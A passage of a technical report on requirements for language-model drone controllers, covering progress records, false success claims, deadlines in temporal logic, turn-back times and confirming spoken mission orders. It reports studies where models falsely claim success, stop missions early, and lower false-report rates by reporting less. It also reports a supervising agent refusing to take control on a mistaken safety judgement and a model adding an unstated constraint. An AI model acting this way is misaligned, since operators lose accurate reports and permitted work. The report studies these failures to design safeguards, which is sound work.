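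The researchers then told the models whenever something blocked the robot's path or an object was out of reach. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but tasks without any report rose by 8.5 points, and full successes rose by only 0.9 points. A model can therefore meet a limit on false reports partly by reporting less. This is another reason to set a separate requirement for each type of error.

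Newer models do better but still make false claims. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had models control a simulated two-armed robot on 25 tasks, with three attempts at each, and used a hidden program to check the result. The table gives the figures for the three setups whose claims they analysed in detail.

| Model and the software running it | Claims of success | False claims of success | Failures correctly reported |
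|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 57 | 3 (5%) | 14 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 5, researchers' own software | 49 | 13 (27%) | 14 of 38 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 41 | 11 (27%) | 12 of 41 |

A requirement that limits "false completion" should specify whether the percentage is of failed attempts or of claims of success. Astra falsely claimed success in 15% of its failed attempts, but only 5% of its claims of success were false. The rescue team needs the second figure because it has to decide whether to believe a report of success.

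That figure also depends on how hard the missions are. Astra succeeded in 55 of its 75 attempts. If it had failed in half and misjudged its successes and failures at the same rates, about 13% of its claims of success would have been false. A supplier could meet a 5% limit by choosing easy test missions, so the requirement should name the test set.

The best physical evidence comes from *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which models had to fly a drone to a target and declare when it had arrived. In simulation, the small model Cosmos3-Edge-2B brought the drone close enough to the target in 26.2% of its runs but never declared arrival. After training on examples of drone actions, it got close enough in 32.5% of runs and completed the task in 31.2%.

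They then made 100 flights with a real DJI Tello, a small quadcopter, using five models. The untrained version of Cosmos again never declared arrival. The trained version succeeded in 55% of its flights, and the much larger Gemini 3.7 Flash in 45%, partly because Gemini was too slow to follow moving targets. Each model made only 20 flights, so the difference between the two could be chance. Training seems to have fixed the missing declarations, but the success rate doesn't account for false ones, because a flight still counts as a success if the model declares arrival too early and then again at the target.

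Some models also stop early. Navaratnarajah and colleagues saw models declare a mission complete within the first few steps, far from the target. Nova Pro used only about 41% of its permitted steps on average and completed none of its missions.

Stopping early is a particular risk when the goal has no clear end. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on experiments in a simulated laboratory. Five of the 35 tasks asked for the best possible result, such as the bridge that carries the most load, and in 80% of the runs on these tasks the model measured at most one design. Some of those runs may have ended because the robot arm couldn't build anything, so 80% probably overstates early stopping. An order to "search as much of the north bank as you can" carries the same risk, because a controller could stop after one leg and claim to have done its best. The mission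 specification should turn such an order into a threshold.

Researchers have paid less attention to repeated work. The closest finding is that InternVL kept moving around after achieving its goal. During a search, a simple safeguard is for the command filter to check the list of squares and reject an order to fly a leg whose squares all count as seen, unless the operator has asked for a second look.

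### Where to keep the record

The simplest design keeps the record in the model's *context*, the text and images it receives at each step. The models that Park and colleagues tested received the latest picture and their last five actions. Outdoors, one action moved the drone at most 3 m, so the record covered no more than the last 15 m of flight. This may be enough for flying to a car, but a search controller with the same context would have no record of the fog on leg 3 by the time it reached leg 6.

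A longer context isn't always better. When Navaratnarajah and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash one recent image, it succeeded in 28.6% of runs. With three images it succeeded in 57.1%, but with five the rate dropped to 30.8%. This test also covered only five missions. One advantage of keeping progress in the context is that it works for any goal an operator can put into words, without extra programming.

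Another design keeps the record outside the model and shows it to the model before each decision, so the model doesn't have to remember it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe *AerialClaw*, a drone framework that gives the model the mission, the state of the drone and its surroundings, and a history of the drone's actions. However, one of the tools lets the model mark the map, so the model could later treat its own mistaken mark as fact. Hildebrandt's design reduces this risk by storing the time and author of every entry. Li and colleagues demonstrated AerialClaw only in software and simulation, and give no success rates.

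Ludwig and colleagues have flown a system of this type called COLA (Collaborative LLM-based Agents). A supervising agent divides a search among three drones, each with its own agent. Software inserts the current mission state into every prompt, and the autopilot determines whether a drone has reached a waypoint.

The team made four live flights, with a safety pilot for each drone. On the first, wind caused some drones to miss waypoints. One missed the last waypoint, which was supposed to trigger its return, and needed a manual override. On the next two flights, the supervising agent refused to take control after take-off because it judged that the safety conditions weren't met, possibly because of a wrong altitude reading. The fourth flight succeeded after the team revised the prompt. During that flight, the operator unexpectedly ordered one drone home and gave its waypoints to another, and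 the agents carried out the change.

Four flights are too few to establish a success rate, but the fourth suggests that an external record can keep up when goals change. The first shows the danger of relying on a single event to recognise completion, and a time limit on the last waypoint would have been a simple backup. If the altitude reading was wrong, the second and third flights show that the record is unreliable when its data is wrong.

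A separate program can also calculate progress itself. For a search, the program uses the drone's position and the camera's angle to work out which squares each photograph covers, then applies the image check. Ramos Silva and Burke's long survey flight offers some support for this approach, since it succeeded under a fixed script and mostly failed under a language model.

Geometry is less useful for measuring progress when a robot folds a shirt or packs a box, so researchers train estimators for such tasks. *ProgressVLA* (2026) describes an estimator that gives a progress value between 0 and 1 at each step, tested on a real two-armed robot. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) presents another estimator, developed on two real logistics tasks with examples of mistakes and recoveries. It uses a series of images because a single image can match several stages of a task.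 Searches have the same problem because different stretches of woodland look similar.

A trained estimator can be less reliable outside the conditions it learned from. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) introduces a model that watches a robot's attempt and judges whether it succeeded. On 268 new recordings of one type of robot arm, it averaged 95.2% accuracy across successes and failures. When given pairs of one success and one failure, it scored the success higher in 99.3% of them, but this fell to 89.0% on recordings from laboratories and robots it hadn't seen before. A team would therefore need to test such a judge on its own drone and terrain. Hildebrandt also warns that agents built on the same model probably make the same mistakes, so a second copy of the controller's model would be a poor judge.

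The best arrangement for the walker search is probably for a separate program to count the squares and write the record, the language model to read the record when choosing the next leg, and the command filter to use it to reject a false "search complete". The six demands then apply mainly to ordinary software, which testers can check more thoroughly than a language model.

This works only for goals that someone has programmed the software to measure. If the operator asks the drone to find out whether a footbridge is safe to cross, the software can't measure progress by counting squares. The controller can report that it has photographed the bridge from both ends, but the operator should look at the pictures before anyone marks the goal as achieved.

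## Specifying deadlines and response times

A controller that perfectly records the ground it has searched can still bring the drone home late. Lateness is easier to specify than progress because a clock can measure it. But a monitor that only checks whether the deadline has passed detects the failure too late to prevent it, so the controller also needs an earlier limit, after which it must turn back.

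### Why no test can fail "the drone shall return"

Engineers test a controller by examining *traces*, time-stamped records of what the system did on each run. For some requirements, no trace can show a failure. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, drew the underlying distinction for computer programs that run side by side. A *safety property* states that something will not happen, and a *liveness property* states that something must happen. "Safety" is a technical term here, so "The drone shall not fly leg 7 twice" is a safety property even though a second pass wouldn't hurt anyone.

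Alpern and Schneider made the definitions exact in *Defining Liveness* (1985) by treating a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it.

- A property is a safety property if every run that violates it reaches a point after which no continuation could satisfy it.
- A property is a liveness property if every finite stretch of a run has at least one continuation that satisfies it.

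"The drone shall return" is a liveness property, so no finite trace can refute it. If a trace ends 1,900 seconds after launch with the drone still circling over the north bank, the drone could still return a minute later. The same is true of a trace that lasts a week. Even a flat battery doesn't refute the requirement, because the definition allows any continuation, including one in which someone finds the drone and carries it back.

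The requirement "The drone shall return within 1,800 seconds of launch" is violated if the drone hasn't landed when 1,800 seconds have passed, and nothing it does afterwards can change that. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, explains that a response with a time limit has many characteristics of a safety property because time keeps moving. The log therefore has to keep recording the time even when nothing happens. If the recorder writes an entry only when the drone receives a command, and the last command came at 1,700 seconds, the trace stops before the deadline and can't show whether the drone met it.

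Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. We can split the earlier candidate requirement, that the controller keep a person in view until another unit has them in view, in this way. The safety property is that the drone doesn't lose the person before the handover. If the requirement also means that the handover must happen, that part is a liveness property, and a tester can't check it without a time limit.

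### Writing deadlines in signal temporal logic

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a formal language for statements about measured quantities over specified periods. Maler and Ničković describe it as an older real-time logic extended with numerical conditions, such as "speed is below 0.5 m/s". Its two most useful operators are *always*, which requires a condition to hold throughout an interval, and *eventually*, which requires it to hold at least once. In research papers, their symbols are □ and ◇, or G and F, with the interval as a subscript.

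With times in seconds after launch, the return deadline for the walker search is:

- eventually (0 to 1,800) *landed*

An earlier example required the controller to send "return home" within 5 seconds of the operator's order. In STL, this becomes:

- always (0 to 1,800) (*return_ordered* → eventually (0 to 5) *return_sent*)

The arrow means "implies", and the inner interval starts at the moment of the order. Engineers can also nest "always" inside "eventually". "When the operator orders a hold, the drone shall slow to below 0.5 m/s within 10 seconds and stay below it for 60" becomes *hold_ordered* → eventually (0 to 10) always (0 to 60) *speed* < 0.5.

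A formula specifies the intended behaviour only if its signals are defined correctly. If *landed* just means "on the ground", the drone satisfies the return deadline before it takes off. The signal has to mean "on the ground after having flown".

During the flight, a monitor can use only the part of the trace recorded so far. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) defines three possible verdicts. The monitor returns "true" if every possible continuation of the trace would satisfy the formula, "false" if every continuation would violate it, and "unknown" otherwise. The table shows the verdicts for a flight in which the controller responds two seconds late.

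| Seconds after launch | Event | Return deadline | Response rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | The operator orders a return | Undecided | Undecided |
| Just after 905 | The 5 seconds run out | Undecided | False |
| 907 | The controller sends "return home" | Undecided | False |
| 1,080 | The drone lands | True | False |

Once the monitor has returned "true" or "false", its verdict never changes. Under the response rule, it therefore can't report any late responses after the first. Zhang and colleagues solve this with a monitor that marks every moment that contributes to a violation. A simpler solution is for a test team to judge each order separately and count the late responses.

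*RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a tool that turns STL formulas into monitors and works with the Robot Operating System, a common framework for robot software. A monitor has no data about the future, so the tool delays its check. At 905 seconds, it checks whether an order came 5 seconds earlier and, if so, whether the command has followed since. The verdict on each order therefore comes up to 5 seconds after the order.

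Yamaguchi and colleagues also warn that a system can satisfy a rule only because nothing triggered it. If the operator never orders a return, the drone passes the response rule even though it never had to respond. A test report should therefore give the number of orders as well as the number of late responses.

STL monitors can also measure the margin by which a system passes or fails, called *robustness*. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a vehicle must stay below a speed of 10, and its robustness falls to −5 when it exceeds the limit by 5. Robustness has the units of the measured quantity, so if the formula defines "home" as being within 5 m of the landing point, the monitor reports the margin in metres. The operator cannot tell from this how many seconds are left.

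### Patterns for common requirements

Formulas like these are easy to get wrong. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) give the example of a robot that must visit the kitchen and then the office. An expert might write "eventually the robot is in the kitchen, and after that it is eventually in the office". But a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again also satisfies this formula. To rule that out, the formula must also require that the robot isn't in the office until it has been in the kitchen.

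To save engineers from solving such problems repeatedly, Menghi and colleagues collected 245 mission requirements from robotics papers and derived 22 patterns from them. Each pattern has a description, examples and a template formula. The patterns cover where a robot must go, what it must avoid and how it must react to events. The table applies four of them to the walker search.

| Pattern | Example | Can a finite trace refute it? |
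|---|---|---|
| Visit | The drone shall fly all ten legs. | No |
| Ordered visit | The drone shall fly leg 1 before leg 2. | Only if it flies leg 2 first |
| Global avoidance | The drone shall stay out of the closed zone. | Yes |
| Upper restricted avoidance | The drone shall fly each leg at most twice. | Yes |

Menghi and colleagues then used the patterns to express 1,154 of 1,251 existing mission specifications (92%). The catalogue is therefore a good place to start, but it has two gaps for a search drone. Its logics can express the order of events but not how long they take, so "visit" is a liveness property, which requires the drone to reach each location eventually but puts no limit on the time taken for the ten legs. A location also counts as visited when the robot is there, even if fog blocks its camera's view.

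Other researchers have produced patterns with time limits. The most useful one for an LLM controller is *Bounded Response*, which requires that whenever one condition holds, another follows within a set time. The response rule for "return home" has this form.

An engineer can also chain bounded responses to divide a total time among several components and people. Suppose the boat must leave within 250 seconds of the camera detecting the walker. The engineer could allow 10 seconds for the controller's alert, 120 for the operator to confirm it, and 120 for the incident commander to confirm it again and send the boat.

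### Calculating the turn-back time

The monitor's verdict on the return deadline stays undecided until the drone lands or the 1,800 seconds run out. To prevent a late landing, the controller needs an earlier limit that leaves the drone enough time to fly home. This limit, the *turn-back time*, is the last moment at which the controller can check its state, decide to carry on, and still get the drone home by the deadline.

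The hazard analysis produced a first version of this limit, which allowed only for the flight home. The full calculation subtracts four allowances from the deadline:

| Allowance | Seconds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flight home | 200 | The farthest point is 1,200 m away, and the drone flies at 6 m/s in the worst wind. |
| Margin | 60 | The drone has to descend and land, and the wind estimate could be wrong. |
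| Checking interval | 30 | The controller checks its state every 30 seconds. |
| Model latency | 20 | The model takes time to turn a check into a command. |

The turn-back time is therefore 1,800 − 200 − 60 − 30 − 20 = 1,490 seconds after launch.

The last two allowances are needed in case the controller checks its state at exactly 1,490 seconds and carries on. Its next check is at 1,520 seconds, and the command to return could take until 1,540. The drone then needs up to 200 seconds to fly home, so it arrives by 1,740, with the 60-second margin intact.

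The checking interval has a large effect on the turn-back time. If the controller checks its state only at the end of each leg, the interval in the worst wind is about 107 seconds, the time needed to fly a 600 m leg and the 40 m to the next one. This brings the turn-back time forward to about 1,413 seconds, so a clock should trigger the checks instead.

The flight-home allowance could also depend on the drone's position. From the entry point, the drone needs only 133 seconds to fly the 800 m home, which would move the turn-back time to about 1,557 seconds. But the drone keeps moving between checks, so the calculation would have to use the farthest point the drone could reach before the next check. For a small search area, using 1,490 seconds throughout is simpler.

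The same figures set a separate limit for the RTA monitor. *Spare time* is the time left until the deadline minus the time needed to fly home from the current position in the worst wind. At 1,540 seconds, a drone at the farthest point has 60 seconds of spare time. If it isn't yet flying home, the monitor should take over, because any further delay uses up the margin.

Spare time also solves the problem with units. An STL monitor can check "always (0 to 1,800) (*airborne* → *spare_time* > 0)", whose robustness is in seconds. If the drone is still at the farthest point at 1,650 seconds, its spare time is −50 seconds, so the monitor has already reported a violation with 150 seconds left before the deadline. The drone might still land on time if the wind is light, so this rule gives some false alarms in exchange for the early warning.

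### Forecasting a shortfall

The turn-back time is set so that the drone can get home, but the incident commander also needs to know early whether it will finish the search. Suppose the operator has interrupted the search several times to examine possible sightings, and five legs remain 1,000 seconds after launch. Each leg takes 640 m of flying, including the 40 m needed to reach it, so the drone still has to fly 5 × 640 = 3,200 m to finish the search.

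| Speed | Legs flown | Time needed | End of search | Before 1,490 s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 5 | 400 s | 1,400 s | Yes |
| 6 m/s | 5 | 533 s | 1,533 s | No |
| 6 m/s | 4 | 427 s | 1,427 s | Yes |

The search goes on as planned at 8 m/s, but at 6 m/s the controller must report a shortfall and drop a leg. Without that leg, the drone can see at most 90% of the ground, so the progress tracker must mark the search as unachievable. The ground teams then have about seven minutes to send someone to the strip the drone will miss before it finishes.

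The drone could probably have flown all five legs and still returned before the deadline. If it finished them at 1,533 seconds, then waited up to 30 seconds for the next check and another 20 for the model, it would arrive by 1,783 seconds. That leaves only 17 seconds to descend, land and absorb any error in the wind estimate. The commander should decide whether searching another tenth of the area is worth that risk.

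The forecast also depends on the assumed speed. A controller that always assumes 6 m/s will drop legs unnecessarily on calm days, while one that assumes 8 m/s will report shortfalls too late. A sensible compromise is to use the drone's average speed over the last two legs for the search and the worst-case speed for the flight home. The average should cover two legs because one may have had a tailwind. The controller should repeat the forecast at every check because the wind may change.

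### Do language models know how much time has passed?

This arithmetic requires the current time, but a language model has no internal clock. Garikaparthi (2026) explains in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that a model reads and writes tokens (pieces of text), and that the same number of tokens can take very different amounts of time. Some providers offer the same model at several speeds.

The most detailed evidence comes from office and programming work. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave three models 222 computer tasks, each with an instruction to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. They also asked the models to forecast how long tasks would take them and, for a set of 23 tasks, to estimate afterwards how long they had taken.

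| Model | Ended within 5% of the requested time | Ended later than that | Typical error in forecasts | Typical error afterwards, without time cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 34% | 2.9 times | about 2.6 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 48% | 3.8 times | 5.4 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 41% | 2.6 times | about 2.6 times |

A typical error of 2.9 times means the forecast was too long or too short by a factor of about 2.9. Most forecasts were too long. The models could check the time while they worked, so the first two columns show how well they used a clock, not how well they manage without one.

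Even Astra's result isn't good enough for the search drone, because five per cent of 1,800 seconds is 90 seconds, more than the safety margin. However, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the models to fill a period, not to finish before a deadline. A model told that lateness is dangerous might stop sooner, so the table doesn't show how often a model would miss a deadline.

In one of their cases, Fable had 75 seconds to answer a hard question, but it reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the clock and answered after 15 minutes. The models ran at their maximum reasoning effort, which a drone team would probably avoid, but a clock still doesn't help a model until the model checks it.

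The last column of the table is more encouraging, because it shows how much the models' accuracy depends on information that software can supply. With timestamps in its record, Sol was typically off by a factor of only 1.07. With a tool that reported the elapsed time, all three models were almost exact.

Showing a model the time remaining can also change its behaviour. Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had models negotiate under a time limit. Models that saw the time remaining at every turn often did much better than models told only the total time at the start. When the limit was a number of turns instead of seconds, the models reached a deal nearly every time, so poor negotiating doesn't explain their difficulty with time limits.

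But showing a model the time isn't always enough. In TicToc, a test that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko summarise, models had to decide whether their information was too old to use, and they kept making mistakes even with timestamps. A model given a timestamp still has to work out how much time has passed and whether it matters, which may be why stating the time remaining directly works better. A drone controller with this weakness might plan the next leg from a battery reading taken before a five-minute hover.

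None of these experiments involved a drone, but they suggest that the software should include the time since launch and the time left in every message to the model, and that the drone's return shouldn't depend on the model acting on this information.

### How long a model takes to answer

The calculation allowed 20 seconds for the model's latency. Whether this is enough depends on the model, where it runs and what it has to process.

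In the flights by Ramos Silva and Burke, the median time for a model to decide on its next step ranged from 0.65 to 3.05 seconds. Sending a command to the drone and receiving the reply took another 0.17 to 0.50 seconds, and the safety checks took about a tenth of a millisecond. One check of the mission may need several steps, such as reading the position, reading the progress record and sending a command. Four steps at the slow end of these ranges take about 14 seconds.

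Models can take much longer to respond to images. *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025) tested models on choosing emergency landing sites from camera images. GPT-5 took 25.8 seconds on average, which exceeds the allowance, while Gemini 2.5 Flash took 3.8 seconds. InternVL 2.5, running on a local computer, took 8.6 seconds. Newer models may be faster, but a team still has to measure its own model's response time, because these times differed more than sixfold on the same input.

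The radio link can add more delay than the model. *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (2026) reports that a field radio took about 8 seconds to transmit one small image. Including the model's response time, the round trip took roughly 10 seconds, during which the search drone would fly 80 m. The researchers therefore ran everything on board.

Running the model on the drone avoids the radio link, but the drone's small computer is slower. *Cloud, Edge, or Split?* (2026) compared three arrangements for a model that interprets images. Splitting the work between the drone and a remote computer took about 2.1 seconds, 24% less than doing everything on board. Doing everything remotely was much faster than either, but these figures leave out the time to send data over the network, so the ranking could reverse on a slow link.

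All these figures are averages or medians, but a deadline has to allow for slow answers. Hosted models in the onboard study averaged 1.6 to 2.8 seconds but sometimes took more than 4.7. A team should record several hundred response times with its own model, prompts and radio link, and repeat the measurement whenever the model or provider changes. It should then choose an allowance that covers nearly all of the recorded times, say 99%, and specify what happens when no answer arrives within it.

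A slow model is a fairly small problem for the turn-back time. Raising the allowance from 20 to 30 seconds moves that time from 1,490 to 1,480 seconds, so the drone searches about 80 m less. The same delay rules the model out for faster duties. *Intelligent Multi-UAV Navigation in ITNTNs* (2026), a simulation study, estimates response times of 0.6 seconds for a small model on the drone and 2.55 seconds for a larger remote one, while the flight controls need an update every 0.05 seconds. In the study, a separate neural network, trained by trial and error, handles those updates and can make 20 of them in the one second between the small model's decisions. The operator alert specified earlier, due within 2 seconds of detecting an aircraft, also shouldn't wait for a model with a median response time of 3 seconds.

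### Which duties to give to a clock

Ordinary software should handle any timing duty that is pure arithmetic or that allows less time than the model's slowest normal answer. The model can keep the duties that need judgement. In the table, the *deadline tracker* is a small program with its own clock, which the language model can read but not change. The time limits in the table are illustrative.

| Duty | Requirement |
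|---|---|
| Supply the time | "While the drone is airborne, the deadline tracker shall add the time since launch and the time left to each message to the LLM controller." |
| Forecast | "When the forecast end of the search is later than the turn-back time, the deadline tracker shall report the shortfall to the operator and the LLM controller within 5 seconds." |
| Shorten the plan | "When the deadline tracker reports a shortfall, the LLM controller shall submit a route that ends before the turn-back time within 20 seconds." |
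| Turn back | "When the turn-back time passes, the LLM controller shall command the return within 50 seconds." |
| Turn back if the model doesn't | "If the spare time falls to 60 seconds while the drone is not flying home, then the RTA monitor shall command the return within 1 second." |
| Obey the operator | "When the operator orders a return, the command filter shall send 'return home' to the autopilot within 1 second." |

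The 50 seconds in the fourth requirement are the checking interval plus the model's latency. The last requirement replaces the controller's 5-second rule. A direct order to return needs no interpretation, so a button, for example, can send it straight to the autopilot.

With these safeguards, the drone should get home on time even if the model stops responding, as long as the wind estimate holds, but the monitor can't ensure that the model finishes the search. In the worst wind, the drone needs 1,193 seconds to reach the area and fly all ten legs, which leaves 297 seconds before the turn-back time. If it hovers after each leg while the model chooses the next one, it pauses nine times, and each pause can last about 33 seconds. If each pause lasted a minute, the drone would have to skip two legs.

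So the model also needs a deadline, such as "While the drone is flying a leg, the LLM controller shall send the command for the next leg at least 10 seconds before the current one ends." A leg takes at least 75 seconds, so even a slow model has time to answer, and the drone doesn't have to stop and wait.

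## Turning a spoken mission into a specification the operator confirms

The progress and timing requirements apply to every mission, but their figures come from each mission's order. For example, if the search drone takes off at two o'clock, "be back by half past two" gives it 1,800 seconds.

A careful system would get from the order to a mission specification in seven steps:

1. Extract only what the operator said.
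2. Mark everything else the mission needs as missing.
3. Ask about the gaps that only a person can fill.
4. Write the result as a structured record and, where a program needs one, a logical formula.
5. Check that the record is consistent and that the drone can carry out the mission.
6. Read the record back to the operator.
7. Store the confirmation.

Researchers have built systems for most of these steps, though each system focuses on only some. A few control drones, and the others control farm robots, household robots or spacecraft. Most of the tests were in simulation.

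### What the order leaves open

"Search the north bank and be back by half past two" has at least five gaps.

| Words | Possible meanings | Why the difference matters |
|---|---|---|
| "the north bank" | The strip beside the water, or everything up to the road | The ground teams may cross off ground the drone never flew over. |
| "search" | Fly over the ground once, or see at least 95% of it | Fog can hide a whole leg. |
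| "back" | Hovering over the landing point, or landed | Descending and landing use up part of the 60-second margin. |
| "half past two" | Local time, or the time on the drone's clock | A drone's clock often runs on Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is an hour behind British summer time. A drone that read 14:30 as UTC would return an hour late. |
| (nothing) | A partial search is acceptable, or it isn't | The controller may have to choose between flying nine legs and not starting. |

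The last gap is the easiest to miss because no word in the order points to it. Looking for ambiguous words won't reveal it, so the system also needs a list of the fields every search mission must have.

### Extracting only what the operator said

*OrbitTAMP* (Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for spacecraft that approach and inspect other spacecraft. A language model turns each command into a record with six fields: priorities, hard limits, the sequence of manoeuvres, the duration of each, the total flight time and the waypoints. The model fills in manoeuvres, times and waypoints only where the command supports them, and marks the rest as unspecified. Other programs complete the record later, but they can't overwrite what the operator specified.

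In one example, the operator asks the spacecraft to drift towards its target, spend one orbit nearby and then withdraw, all within five orbits. The record contains the one orbit nearby and the five-orbit limit, but leaves the lengths of the drift and the withdrawal open. The planner then sets them to 2.5 and 1.5 orbits, which uses all five.

To test the model, Takubo and colleagues wrote each correct record first and then used templates to generate a command from it, so they knew the right answer exactly. The table shows how often each method recovered the whole record without error. Each column covers 100 commands that the researchers had not used to develop their instructions or rules.

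| Method | Familiar phrasing | Terse radio style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small model | 78% | 70% |
| Ministral3-8B-Instruct, a small model | 70% | 71% |
| Hand-written rules, no language model | 92% | 57% |

The small models need only about 10 GB of memory, so they may be able to run on board. They also improve when ordinary software checks their records and returns faulty ones for revision. On the commands used for development, this raised Qwen's score from 75% to 88%.

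Even 98% falls well short of the earlier suggested target of one dangerous error in 1,000 commands, although some of the remaining errors may be harmless. Templates also produce tidier commands than people do. An operator beside a river may hesitate, correct a place name halfway through, or say "the usual area".

A model can also add a constraint that nobody stated, as Han and colleagues warned. In *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026) gave three models an order for a driverless school bus. The description mentioned a construction zone where work would start the next day. GPT-4o's formula still kept the bus out of the zone for the first 26 of the mission's 60 time steps, even though, according to its explanation, the bus could safely cross the zone that day.

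The spacecraft planner fills in default priorities and hard limits when the operator gives none. This saves time, but the record should label each default so that the operator can tell it apart from an instruction.

### Deciding which gaps to ask about

The system should ask the operator about a gap in the spoken mission when the answer would change something the stakeholders care about and no map, rule or sensor can supply that answer. Asking about every gap would take too long, and the system can fill many of them without the operator. For example, a planner can calculate the spacing between legs from the camera's field of view.

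Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, describe a more formal way to decide. Their system, SafeGate, intercepts a command before the robot plans anything. A language model looks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards, first in the task, then in the surroundings, then in what it knows about the person. The model must also list missing information and mark which items are critical. For "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", the daughter's age could be critical.

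The system then tries to match each hazard to a template that people have written in advance, with conditions that prevent the hazard. Fixed rules make the decision:

- **Reject** the command if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, such as throwing a knife at a person.
- **Defer** if critical information is missing, if it is unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented, if the model is unsure about a critical hazard, or if a hazard has no template.
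- **Authorise** the command otherwise.

Most deferrals produce a question for the user. But when a hazard has no template, an answer isn't enough, and someone has to write a new template first.

An authorised command gets a *task safety contract* with three kinds of condition: *invariants* must always hold, *guards* must hold before a particular action, and *abort conditions* stop the task. For the walker search, an invariant could keep the drone out of closed zones, and a guard could require a confirmed specification before take-off. The abort conditions need adapting because SafeGate halts the robot immediately, which suits a kitchen robot, but the search drone should fly home instead.

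Obi and colleagues tested the system on 230 expert-selected commands, as well as in simulation and on a real robot. They report that it accepted far fewer defective commands than the alternatives and still accepted most harmless ones. The rules always give the same decision for the same input, but that input comes from a language model. If the model doesn't list "partial search acceptable?" as a critical gap, the rules can't trigger a question to the operator about it.

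van de Laar, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *VernaCopter*, used a blunter rule for their drone planner. In its conversation mode, the instructions tell the model to ask at least one question about every task. Their experiments used single commands without a conversation, so they don't show whether the questions helped.

For the walker search, three questions would probably be enough. The system could show the north bank on a map and ask whether the outline is right. It could ask whether the drone must be on the ground by 14:30, and why. It could also ask what the drone should do if it can't finish the search in time.

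The questions also use up flying time. If they delay take-off by four minutes, the drone has 1,560 seconds left until half past two. The turn-back time moves from 1,490 to 1,250 seconds after launch, which is only 57 seconds more than the drone needs to reach the area and fly all ten legs in the worst wind. The record should therefore store the deadline as a clock time and convert it to seconds only at launch. A system that fixed the limit at 1,800 seconds when the operator spoke would bring the drone home four minutes late.

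### Writing the record and the formula

After the questions, the mission specification for the walker search might look like this:

| Field | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Rectangle of 600 m by 400 m on the map | Order, outline corrected by the operator |
| Search is complete when | 95% of the squares count as seen | Default, set by the rescue service |
| Deadline | Landed by 14:30 local time | Order and answer |
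| Reason for the deadline | A helicopter needs the airspace at 14:35 | Answer |
| If time runs short | Return on time and list the unseen squares | Answer |
| Height, spacing, order of legs | Unspecified | Left to the planner |

The third column matters as much as the second. If an incident investigator asks why the drone left woodland unsearched, the team can tell whether that choice came from the operator, a default or the planner.

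The deadline then becomes the STL formula used earlier, "eventually (0 to 1,800) *landed*", with the number recalculated at launch. Because a partial search is acceptable, "see 95% of the squares" remains a goal. If the system added it to the formula as a condition, a planner would reject the whole mission whenever the wind made that coverage impossible.

van de Laar and colleagues tested whether this intermediate step is worth the trouble. In their system, GPT-4o translated the command into STL and an optimiser calculated the path. In the comparison system, the model chose the path directly. One task was to reach a goal among dense obstacles. The other was a treasure hunt, in which the drone had to collect a key before it could go through a door to a chest.

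| Task | Result | With STL and an optimiser | Model chooses the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | Reached the goal | 50 of 50 | 23 of 45 |
| Obstacles | No collision | 50 of 50 | 16 of 45 |
| Treasure hunt | Reached the goal | 50 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Treasure hunt | No collision | 50 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

Language models have improved a lot since 2024, so the gap may be smaller now, but it hasn't obviously closed. When Takubo and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Terra to plan spacecraft trajectories without the record format, it rarely produced one that matched the command, partly because it often reached its output limit before answering (on 69 of the 100 radio-style commands, for example). With the format and a list of permitted manoeuvres, the same model did much better, even when it filled in the whole plan at once. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the model a well-designed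 record to fill in.

If a system translates a command only once, it has nothing to compare the translation with. In *As You Wish*, Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026) have two separate copies of a model read the same command for a farm robot. One writes the mission plan, and the other writes a formula in linear temporal logic, which can express the order of events but not clock times. A program generates sample runs that satisfy the formula, and a model from a different company judges whether they match the command. Finally, SPIN, a long-established verification program, checks every possible run of the plan against the formula.

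At first, the two copies share only the number of tasks each has found. Zuzuárregui and Carpin noticed that sharing anything more, even trivial details, biased the copies towards each other's interpretation. Keeping them separate helped with the order "take 2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", which could mean two readings of each tree, one of each, or two taken between them. The judging model rejected the first formula, and the system corrected it.

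The system succeeded in 63 of 70 attempts, five at each of 14 missions. It detected 16 conflicts between its components and resolved 10. Most of the failures came from two vaguely worded missions, each of which succeeded only twice. The system also cannot determine whether the plan or the formula is wrong when they disagree. It treats the formula as wrong until the judge has approved it, and then treats the plan as wrong.

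### Checking consistency and feasibility

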